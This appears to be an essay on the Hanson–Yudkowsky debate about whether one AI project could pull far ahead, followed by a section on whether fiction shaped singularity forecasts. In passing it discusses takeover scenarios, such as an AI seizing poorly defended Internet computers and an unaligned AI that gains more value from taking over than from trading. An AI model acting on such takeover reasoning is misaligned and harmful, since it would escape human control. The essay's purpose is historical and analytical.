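The dispute began on the Extropians list in September 1998. Yudkowsky had described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", counting neural networks, Eurisko and the speech-understanding program Hearsay II among the wins. Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, Yudkowsky should be able to write them down on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was far from true, Hanson thought that progress must depend on many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to collect. He added that Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, had come to the same view.

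Hanson's argument shows that a big insight is not enough without experience. Someone can read the theory of natural selection on a single page and still not be a biologist. But the argument doesn't rule out that, among teams that already have the experience, one more insight might put the team that finds it far ahead.

The next day, Yudkowsky complained that without a specific AI design to discuss, people could only exchange "battling analogies". In a second message, he accepted that a lack of big wins from intelligence would probably count against any version of the Singularity, not only his own, so the two men agreed fairly early about what was at stake.

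### The precedent of the human brain

Ten years later, Yudkowsky's main precedent for one system pulling far ahead was the human brain. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and by his figures the two species still share 95 per cent of their genetic material. "We fell up the stairs," he wrote, guessing that one improvement had led to another in our ancestors, while chimpanzees never made the first. In his account, modelling other minds helped our ancestors to model their own, which helped with language, which led to politics and so to a greater need for cleverness.

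He then wrote a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who are watching the first talking hominids and have never seen intelligence before. The Skeptic expects chimpanzees to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas, and cites the law of comparative advantage, by which trade can benefit both sides even if one is worse at everything. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return is worth. Häggström enjoyed the dialogue, but remarks in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* that it reminded him of the "Galileo gambit", in which a crank points out that people laughed at Galileo too. The fact that surprising things have happened before doesn't make any particular surprise likely.

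Hanson made a more specific objection about how innovations spread. Useful genes hardly ever pass between species, so the innovations in early human brains could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, however, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited the advantage of whoever had them first. Hanson asked what would stop an AI's innovations from spreading in the same way. The precedent of the brain therefore supports locality only if innovations spread between AI programs more as they do between species than as they do between people.

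### Why the gains might stay put

On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI programs are so different from one another that they can hardly share anything they have learned. If two programs each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further thoughts on that concept. The two are then in effect thinking in different languages, even if they run the same code. Sharing is much harder if their designs also differ. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games for a new program, but could not buy a finished understanding of chess and add it to the program. It was easier to give each program the raw examples and let it learn from them again.

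The same barrier would apply to improvements in design. A program that finds a better way to store its memories can change its own code fairly easily, but a program whose memory works differently may have no use for the change. Programs that understood AI well enough to translate improvements for one another could also improve themselves. Yudkowsky therefore expected the takeoff to start before programs could trade many improvements.

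He also rejected the idea of an economy of specialist AIs, in which one does biology, another does law, and only all of them together can do what a person does. He argued that human skill in any one subject draws on the whole brain, so an AI with human-like skill at biological research but at nothing else would be like a global economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. On this view, the first machine that was really good at one such job would also be able to learn most of the others.

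Even if AIs did trade improvements, nobody could install a better algorithm in a human brain. Yudkowsky compared humanity in such an economy to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. So he thought that a takeoff shared among many AIs would leave people behind as surely as one inside a single machine, unless the AIs wanted to help them.

In a comment, he gave one more reason to expect a single winner. Many people can use a good design at once, but only one party can control a particular computer. An AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet could then defend them against other AIs.

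### Why they might leak

Hanson analysed the question as an economist would analyse competition between lawnmower makers. On 16 November 2008 he listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap grows if earlier wins help bring later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if firms need supplies from one another, share standards or can see what their rivals are doing. Yudkowsky said he agreed with all of them and added several of his own.

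Hanson thought the first mover's lead had been shrinking throughout history. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every other form. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over their neighbours, mainly because information leaked far more easily by then. No tool or company had taken over the economy by improving itself in private, and Engelbart's team did not come close to doing so, even with the best tools of its day.

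In a 1999 essay reprinted during the debate, Hanson suggested that belief in a local takeoff is one of several "dreams of autarky", or self-sufficiency. In his view, people evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and they still picture the future that way, but real technologies depend on advances made all over the world. For one group to grow into a world power alone, its field of technology would have to be both very powerful and independent of all other fields. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for a person.

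Hanson also thought that an AI project would have good reasons to trade, since keeping its improvements secret would mean giving up money for further research that it could earn by selling them. A few days after Yudkowsky's post about incompatible designs, he replied that almost every new technology begins in many styles and later converges on a few, as cars did after the age of steam. The variety of AI designs in 2008 might therefore be only a sign that the field was young.

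### Copied brains

Hanson thought engineers were more likely to reach human-level AI first by whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working copy on a computer, than by programming it. Based on past trends, he guessed this would take two to six decades. Emulation requires no deep theory of intelligence, and he expected most later gains in efficiency to come from many small improvements. He also expected a project to start selling emulated workers once they cost less than human ones, so others would soon share in the benefits.

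Carl Shulman, a guest on the blog, argued that even this route could produce a single winner. The first project with affordable emulations could copy its own best engineers and set them to work on making emulations cheaper. He described the process with three quantities:

ds/dt = h × e

Here s is the number of researcher-years spent on the design, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As s rises, the design gets better, so e rises too. If h is small, each improvement adds only a few researchers, and diminishing returns may stop the process. If a government gives the project a large part of the country's computers, each improvement adds many researchers, and the same design might improve explosively.

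Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a project that keeps its copied engineers for its own work gives up the money it could earn by renting them out, and that anyone else with money can invest in research too. Shulman answered that other people's money buys much less if only one project knows how to make the copies. Another guest, the economist James Miller, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow what it needed to catch up.

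Shulman had the stronger argument, because Hanson assumed that rivals could rent the copied engineers, and a project that wants to win need not offer them. Hanson nearly conceded this a week later. He wrote that if one group made the last breakthrough when computers were already far cheaper than human wages, it could gain "enormous wealth" and use it as it saw fit. In 2014 he again allowed that emulations might bring a sudden gain, because an emulation that almost works isn't much use.

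### Cyc

Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views were easiest to test on Cyc, Lenat's hand-typed store of common knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his time. He wrote that without the right algorithms, a store of facts was only "a tape recorder playing back human words". Hanson admired Cyc and found Lenat's reasoning plausible. Lenat held that machines learned slowly because they knew so little, and that people had to enter enough knowledge by hand before machines could read and learn for themselves. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought.

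One reader raised the possibility of an AI that skips databases like Cyc and goes straight to Wikipedia and the open web. Hanson thought AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings". The opposite happened, as language models learned from those writings and the companies that built them did not start from Cyc. Yudkowsky was right that hand-entered facts would not produce a mind. A machine does have to know a great deal, as Lenat argued, but people did not have to enter that knowledge by hand.

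### One decision-maker

If one project pulled far enough ahead, it could choose to become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. Examples would include a superintelligence with its own nanotechnology and a world government with its own army. Yudkowsky stressed that this was a claim about what technology would make possible, and that it didn't imply the winner would use this option to hurt anybody.

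He distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, nobody can get far ahead, even by keeping secrets. In a steep one, a leader who shares will keep only a small advantage, but one who doesn't will come to dominate everyone. In a landscape with cliffs, even if the projects share everything until the last day, the next discovery will give its finder the option of taking over. He thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs.

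In his 29 November post *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson warned that people can treat any big technology as a winner-take-all war, and that if enough of them do, they will get one. Governments had already wasted a great deal of money on races they thought they had to win. He told Yudkowsky that announcing you are building an AI that will take over the world "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". Yudkowsky replied that his project had not stabbed anybody, and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket.

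Yudkowsky held that fear can cause a race only in a steep landscape, so Hanson's warning matters most if AI is steep. The warning isn't evidence that AI has no cliffs. Yudkowsky also gave a simple calculation in which an AI without human values gets 10 units of value from sharing and trading and 1,000 from taking over the universe. This explains why such an AI would take over if it could, but gives no reason to expect that it will be able to.

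Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind, and wrote that if Yudkowsky's assumptions were true, he "might well join" Yudkowsky's coalition. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent because he thought countless independent powers would waste the universe's resources on seizing and defending territory. If a fast takeoff proved impossible, he would still have wanted a singleton, perhaps under a constitution and majority vote.

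### From the trading firm to AlphaGo Zero

According to Hanson, the main disagreement in the live debate of June 2011 was over how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky pointed again to humans' dominance over chimpanzees, and noted that a person who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. Hanson replied that people stood out because they could pass on what they had learned. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought this shift showed little, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

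When the book appeared, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2013) that a superintelligence, if one ever came, would arrive gradually and in many places. He was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

Hanson read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and complained that it assumed a local explosion. He asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, since the others were already trying as hard as they could. He argued that if better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps the others almost as much. He described intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He compared Bostrom's project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" alone and waves it around in the town square until people bow down.

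One reader answered with the shipping container, a good example of a big win from one simple idea. Malcolm McLean reorganised world trade with a metal box, using ships, lorries and ports that already existed. But other companies soon used containers too, and McLean did not take over the world's trade. An insight as powerful as Yudkowsky hoped for can therefore still spread to competitors as quickly as Hanson expected.

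AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a later version of his case. Hanson asked how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in large pieces. He said that no academic field is lumpy when judged by how often researchers cite each paper, and that most innovation comes from many small advances. Citations are a rough measure, though, because they don't measure how much a paper improves a machine. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, an interview with Richard Hanania (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he added that the world already has "superintelligences" in the form of companies, which improve only slowly.

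Go provided the first new evidence that both men took seriously. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued in October 2017 that DeepMind's new program favoured his side. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better without any of it. It was also simpler than its predecessors, with one neural network in place of two. It came from a single laboratory rather than a market in which many companies sell one another components. Go programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far better than them in about two years, without any self-improvement.

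Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted this. He said he had lost money betting against such fast progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". In September 2021 he said that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" during the 2010s than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. Yudkowsky was conceding errors in his own forecasts, but progress was even further from Hanson's picture than from Yudkowsky's.

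Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple general tool. Computer science already had several, such as methods for sorting lists, and each performs far better than people at tasks in many fields. He thought that a machine able to do most jobs would need complicated combinations of such tools, so one more was little evidence either way. His claim had always been about one system competing with the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and Go is much narrower than that. He conceded that "neither view can be easily and clearly proven wrong".

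One reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complicated.

### What the laboratories built

Something like that trend followed. Today's language models do far more kinds of work than those of 2018, using much the same basic design, the transformer, but vastly more computing power and data. A single model writes code, answers legal questions and helps with biology. Yudkowsky was therefore right to reject the economy of specialists, and Hanson's 2017 estimate that human-level AI might take centuries looks badly wrong. Hanson could still say that the complexity he expected exists in the billions of weights set during training. But he had expected it to slow a single project down because programmers would have to write it piece by piece or buy it from other firms, and they didn't have to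 do either.

Hanson was much closer to the truth about who would build such systems. As he predicted, they came from specialists in a worldwide economy rather than from a team in a basement. The leading laboratories employ thousands of people, depend on other companies for chips and on millions of strangers for text, and sell access to their models to pay for the next ones.

The big insight also spread. Google researchers invented the transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model the next year. In late 2026, several laboratories score close together on indices that combine many tests. On 28 October a Google model took first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Three weeks later Google's next release came third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, are some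 months behind. If ability doubled every year, a three-month lead would be an advantage of about 19 per cent, which is not enough to take over the world.

AIs can share knowledge more easily than Yudkowsky expected. He had said that they would need a special language to do so, and human text serves as one for language models. A company can train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and so gain some of the better model's abilities without knowing how it works inside. Most designs have also converged, as Hanson predicted. Still, as Yudkowsky expected, each large laboratory trains its main models from raw data and doesn't buy ready-made knowledge from the others.

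His December 2008 post also listed courses that AI might take. In one, programmers with only partial insight push a machine smoothly up to average human ability, while the machine can't do much to improve its own design. He thought this possible but unlikely, and wrote that it would count as "a hit against me to some degree". Language models took roughly this course. He also said that such a machine should not keep improving smoothly past the level of very clever people without setting off an intelligence explosion. Models have now passed most experts in mathematics and programming, and people still have to run the months of training that produce each successor. This is at least close to what he ruled out, but models are doing a growing share of AI research, so the explosion could still come later.

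None of this tests the central claim, because no system yet improves itself without people. Today's innovations leak largely through people, who publish papers, change employers and sell products that others can study. If AI did nearly all the research inside one laboratory, rivals would have fewer employees to hire and the laboratory would have less reason to publish. Public rankings also leave out the stronger models that the leading laboratories keep for their own use. A laboratory could follow Shulman's plan, with software in place of copied brains, by using its best model to develop the next one and selling only older versions. As Hanson said in 2014, it would then lose some of the revenue that pays for its computers. Its rivals might also be following the same plan.

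The forecast that a single project would pull ahead differs somewhat from the stories in which a lone machine awakens. In most of those stories, the machine belongs to a large institution, such as an army, a telephone system or the government of the Moon, and is already the biggest computer around when it wakes. Only Ryan's P-1 begins as the work of one student. The small team with a secret is closer to Captain Nemo, as Hanson remarked. The stories also seldom explain why nobody else has an equally good machine, and when there is a rival, as in *Colossus* and Vinge's prologue, it is part of the plot. Yudkowsky had to explain why rivals would fall behind, and he gave reasons that people could check, such as the difficulty of sharing knowledge between different designs. That reason has held up rather badly so far, and the powerful general methods he expected have arrived in several laboratories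 at once.

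## Did fiction shape the picture?

Hanson mentioned Captain Nemo only in passing, but other critics have made the resemblance to fiction their main complaint. They may mean that the forecasters took the idea from stories, that stories make it seem more likely than it is, or that people who enjoy such stories decided which futures got discussed. Any of these claims could be true without the others. The first is the easiest to check, because several people in the forecasters' circle wrote down what they had read.

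### Reading histories

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled finding the idea at 16 in a library copy of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. On page 47 he read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity". His first thought was "Yes, he's right", and his next was that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity".

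The passage on page 47 that converted Yudkowsky was a piece of non-fiction in a book of fiction. In it, Vinge explained why he had failed to write a story. He had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and "found myself precipitated over an abyss", as Yudkowsky quoted him in a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in 2000.

Yudkowsky would not have learned to expect a takeoff of days from Vernor Vinge's "True Names" (1981). Its hostile AI grows from a scrap of a cancelled government security program, and Erik Sofge notes in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* that it "slowly grew" over years. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, credits the novella with imagining AIs as relentless self-improvers, so it may have suggested the idea of recursive self-improvement, though not the speed. In December 1998 Yudkowsky joked that anyone who read it too early would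 expect "a slow AI seventy years away, just like in the book". He recommended reading two non-fiction books first, Ed Regis's tour of fringe science *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

Other members of the Extropians list also started with Vinge. Hal Finney first found the idea in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters miss the Singularity and find the Earth empty of people. He understood the cause to be a technology that joined human minds, without advanced AI. Dan Clemmensen had read science fiction since he was ten, and "True Names" started him thinking about the Singularity. But he didn't consider timescales until 1995, when he found a website by Anders Sandberg, another member. He then decided the Singularity was highly likely before 2006 and almost certain before 2015.

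The fullest account is by Fehlinger (1999), in *Remembrance of things transhuman (long)*. He knew many stories in which mankind changes suddenly, among them "Blood Music" and a 1963 television episode in which a professor's machine turns a Welsh miner into a superhuman. He took the sudden changes for plot devices and still thought of human change in terms of tens of thousands or millions of years. In 1976 a friend startled him by saying that there would be no recognisable human beings within a thousand years. *Marooned in Realtime* shortened the timescale he had in mind to a few hundred years. In *Remembrance of things transhuman (rest)*, sent an hour later, he credited the last two steps to non-fiction. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* suggested to him that the change might come in his own lifetime, and Yudkowsky's essay argued that it was unavoidable within decades.

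Vinge's books introduced several of these people to the idea. A short timescale is one of the features that make the forecast look like a plot, but Clemmensen and Fehlinger got theirs mainly from essays and websites. People who read the novels also didn't all come to the same belief. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More recalls reading *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989 and *A Fire Upon the Deep* in February 1993, and he still expected a surge without a sudden break.

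### A novelist with a forecast

Vinge wrote both the novels and the essay that made the Singularity famous, which makes it hard to separate fiction from argument. He concluded from his failure to write a story about a superhuman mind that nobody can foresee what such minds will do. That is reasonable, because anyone who could predict all of a chess champion's moves would play as well as the champion. But it gives no reason to think that such minds are coming, or coming quickly. His arguments for that were the trends in computing and the analogy with evolution in his 1993 essay, where he wrote that developments once expected in "a million years" would probably happen in the next century.

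Vinge already believed the Singularity was coming when he wrote *Marooned in Realtime* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Readers who got the idea from those novels therefore got a mathematician's real forecast without his doubts. The new mind simply arrives in the prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whereas his 1993 essay considered that the Singularity might never happen.

Novelists also took ideas from the forecasters. Max More recalled on Roots of Progress that Charles Stross had drawn the many ideas in his novel *Accelerando* from years of reading the Extropians list. When Yudkowsky announced his own list in 1999, he hoped the science-fiction authors on it would learn to present the subject accurately. A novel of the 2000s may therefore resemble the forecast because its author had read the forecasters.

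### The rapture of the nerds

Some critics trace the idea to religion instead. Many evangelical Christians believe that God will carry the faithful up to heaven before the world's last troubles, an event they call the Rapture. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) helped to popularise the joke that the Singularity is a rapture for nerds, although in the novel the nerds turn out to be right. Harvey Newstrom made the same comparison on the Extropians list in August 2001. He argued that every generation believes it is on the edge of cataclysmic change, and that this belief gave rise to ancient apocalyptic writings.

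Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the charge its most careful form in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil and spent time among the roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University. He argued that in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, believers feel out of place in a world divided between good and evil. They expect a new world soon, where they will live in purified bodies. In the robotic version, the evil is the slow and mortal body, the new body is a machine, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees the outcome. Geraci also thought such promises helped researchers win money and prestige.

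Yudkowsky's 1998 message fits much of Geraci's pattern. In it, he looked forward to a "Final Dawn" and reworked the line of Hindu scripture that Robert Oppenheimer associated with the first atomic test. He also wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of the outcomes he feared varied between 0 and 90 per cent. He meant this to guard against wishful thinking, since a person who can accept every outcome doesn't need to distort the evidence. But most people would call a commitment that barely responds to probabilities a kind of faith. The important difference from Geraci's pattern is that Yudkowsky no longer assumed the new minds would save anybody. He accepted that they might take us apart "for spare atoms", and his message promised believers no new bodies.

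The web developer Maciej Cegłowski drew on both religion and fiction in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who argue, irrefutably, that a UFO will arrive in two years. In his view, their robes, remote compound and habit of speaking in unison would still be good reasons to suspect a cult. Cegłowski called this the outside view and applied it to AI risk, whose believers, he said, imagine building a god, feel they must act at once, and ask for money. He counted four ways superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal. He also compared believers to children in a tent who frighten themselves with their own shadows, and recommended better science fiction, especially Stanisław Lem's.

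The outside view gives different results depending on what you compare the believers with. Cegłowski began his talk with the physicists of 1945 who asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They too were a small group of clever people worrying about the end of the world, and he called their concern legitimate, but they could do the calculation. In 2016 he could fairly say that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the line in June 2026 but left out "given our current technology". A few months later METR published its measurement of how much AI research had sped up at Anthropic, which believers and sceptics can both use as evidence.

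The computer scientist Newport makes a similar complaint in non-religious terms in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* In his view, the rationalists had thought about rogue AI for so long that, when anything suddenly seemed possible, they decided they had been proved right. This is plausible, but people whose warnings were correct would also feel vindicated. Newport also argued that progress was stalling well short of superintelligence, but the past year's results have contradicted this.

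### HAL and the singleton

The AI researcher Yorick Wilks claimed in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) that science fiction had directly influenced Bostrom and was a motivation behind *Superintelligence*. He asked why there should be only one superintelligence, and why it should keep its goals forever when people change theirs. He found no good answer in the book and thought the idea came from HAL, a single machine that is good at everything and has a goal unknown to the crew. He also called Bostrom's equation for takeoff speed "decorative" mathematics and noted that it looks like Ohm's law.

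Wilks's complaint about the equation is fair, since nobody knows how to measure its terms. But his only evidence of influence is a resemblance, and he admitted that Bostrom doesn't mention science fiction in the passage. The resemblance is also loose, since HAL never improves itself, its twin on Earth disagrees with it about a faulty part, and one astronaut manages to shut it down. Bostrom also had his own arguments for thinking that a fast takeoff would leave rivals no time to catch up, and that a machine would protect its goals because it could not achieve them after giving them up. Wilks suggested that a superintelligence might revere its human makers as people worship theirs, which attributes a very human feeling to a machine.

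### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky's main answer to this kind of criticism is *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461) traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. Yudkowsky wrote that people responded to the subject of advanced AI more than half the time by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected that a novelist can't write "I don't know". His example is a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. An author has to choose one, and every such choice makes the story more vivid but less probable.

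People often judge a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. John Carroll found in 1978 that people who had imagined a particular candidate winning an election were more inclined to expect that candidate to win.

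These experiments make it plausible that a novel could raise a reader's estimate of how likely FOOM is, but they didn't involve AI or novels. Fiction may also lower the estimate. Sofge suggested that the powerful ignore the Singularity because they recognise it as science fiction. Yudkowsky noted that people who had seen *Terminator 2* didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, but he thought they treated Skynet's war as a precedent, as if it had happened on another planet.

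His best argument also creates a difficulty for him. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits can pick out one from about 10^30. To ask whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is to jump to one specific possibility without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering, when the last two bits only reduce four candidates to one. By the same reasoning, if readers took their picture of the future ready-made from Vinge, they skipped most of the work of singling it out, however good their later arguments were. Even if each of FOOM's six parts is a simple yes or no, there are 64 combinations to consider.

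The best evidence for the charge that a narrow circle chose which futures to discuss is the circle's membership. *A double feature on the extropians* lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Drexler and Minsky among the prominent members of the extropian mailing list. When Hanson collected comments on Vinge's concept in 1998, at least three of the thirteen commentators, Benford, Broderick and David Brin, were novelists. People with other interests might have started with different futures. A literary scholar writing for Metanexus also turned to science fiction, but used it to ask how advanced technology would affect children, families and economic institutions. The circle did discuss alternatives, however, and two of its members, Hanson and More, spent years arguing for slower or more widely shared change.

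Yudkowsky describes a slip of his own in the essay. Somebody had based an argument on Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime* who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a person who didn't exist. He had made a similar slip in his 2000 letter, citing a novel where a reader would expect evidence. He wrote that *A Fire Upon the Deep* "shows" that enhanced minds are better at enhancing intelligence, though he may have meant "depicts", and he had other arguments for the claim.

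The critic Dale Carrico, in Amor Mundi's *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), quoted Fehlinger's complaint that hard-core futurists now dismissed all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. Isabella Hermann made a more useful distinction in a 2021 article in *AI & Society*, arguing that the AI in films is usually a dramatic device or a metaphor for social problems, so we can learn about those problems from it without taking it as a forecast.

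### Slow stories and fast machines

In his 1998 reply to Finney, Yudkowsky pointed out that Vinge's earlier stories were mostly about enhanced people, and that only *A Fire Upon the Deep* had powerful minds that were pure AI. Enhanced people have to develop better technology before it can enhance them again, while a self-improving AI can skip that step and improve itself directly. If slower change suits stories better, as he said, a forecaster who copied them would likely have predicted slow enhancement. On this view, Yudkowsky's expectation of a fast AI counts against the idea that he copied it from fiction.

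The remark describes Vinge's work fairly well, since even the AI in "True Names" takes years to grow. It works less well as a general defence, because most of the famous plots about an AI awakening take days or less. A reader could easily have got the idea of a sudden takeover from Brown or the *Terminator* films. But those stories don't explain how one improvement leads to the next, and Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of pages about designing a mind that could keep improving itself.

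### What the forecasters left out

The most obvious element of fiction missing from this writing is consciousness as the trigger. Vinge kept a trace of it in 1993, when he imagined that networks might seem to wake up, but Yudkowsky's seed AI needs only to understand its own design.

Yudkowsky also dropped the resentful machine of fiction. Kanta Dihal's chapter in *AI Narratives* (2020) connects stories of robot rebellion with the history of slavery and slave revolts, in which the oppressed have every reason for anger. In the preface to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky observed that people imagine AIs as enemies, allies or comrades, and traced all three to human social instincts. He argued that selfishness and the urge to retaliate evolved because animals that hit back did better than those that didn't. A designed program has no such ancestors, so it would retaliate only if its makers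 gave it the urge or if it worked out that retaliation served some other goal. The remaining danger is a machine that uses people as material because it doesn't care about them. This reasoning suits a hand-written program better than today's language models, which learn from human writing, including stories about resentful machines, and can imitate it.

The forecasters also dropped the ending in which humans win. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's 2002 question about when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. He complained that *The Matrix* makes people think of a long struggle against robot armies, when a superintelligence might win at once. The machines do win in some earlier fiction, such as "Answer" and *Colossus*.

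These changes show that the forecasters had reasons for rejecting parts of the plot, but they may still have started with it and corrected it later. The last paragraph of Yudkowsky's 1998 message suggests this. In it, "the greatest hacker of them all" finishes the program and watches what he knows is the "Final Dawn". The scene has one hero and one moment, would make a good ending for a novel, and is close to what Cegłowski later mocked as comic-book ethics.

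### What would settle it

Historians can sometimes show that a story influenced a forecast. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, *The World Set Free*, in 1932, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. In 1934 he sent pages of the novel to an industrialist and wrote in the accompanying letter that the writers might prove more accurate than the scientists. The letter is good evidence of the novel's influence because Szilard wrote it at the time. The forecast he was supporting turned out to be correct.

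The best evidence on whether fiction shaped the idea of FOOM would be notes or drafts that a forecaster wrote before reading Vinge. Details that match the fiction would also help, especially arbitrary ones, because two writers are unlikely to invent the same arbitrary detail independently. Comparing equally well-informed people who had and hadn't read such fiction would help too.

Cahoon (2001), in *origin of ideas, civilization, reading list*, asked how many members of the Extropians list had thought of the Singularity on their own, and said that he had. In a later message, which Sandberg quoted, he explained that an AI better than its creators at making AI can make a better one, and so a cycle begins. He was "not particularly concerned" with how fast it would go. If his memory is right, he had independently reached something like Good's argument, without the claim that the process would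 take only days or hours. Clemmensen thought the concept a simple extrapolation of well-understood phenomena, which might explain why several people would arrive at it. Sandberg replied that the phenomena were "hardly simple or well-understood".

In an earlier thread, in June 1999, members listed their influences. Sandberg named Lem, Clarke and the novelist Olaf Stapledon, but also Moravec and the physicists Frank Tipler and Freeman Dyson. Another member put Clarke first and also credited the undersea explorer Jacques Cousteau. Scott Badger admitted that the pop song "In the Year 2525" was one of the first things to make him think seriously about the future. The member who started the thread hoped to find a pattern that would help spread the group's ideas, not to test where they came from.

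Such recollections aren't very reliable. Clemmensen remembered reading "True Names" in 1980, a year before it was published. Natasha Vita-More warned in 1999 that people like to name science-fiction authors because those names come easily to mind, and that people claim thinkers who agree with them as their intellectual forebears, regardless of who actually spread the ideas. Nobody seems to have studied this properly. The list's archives are public, so a historian could check whether members who named Vinge expected a faster takeoff than members who named Moravec or Dyson.
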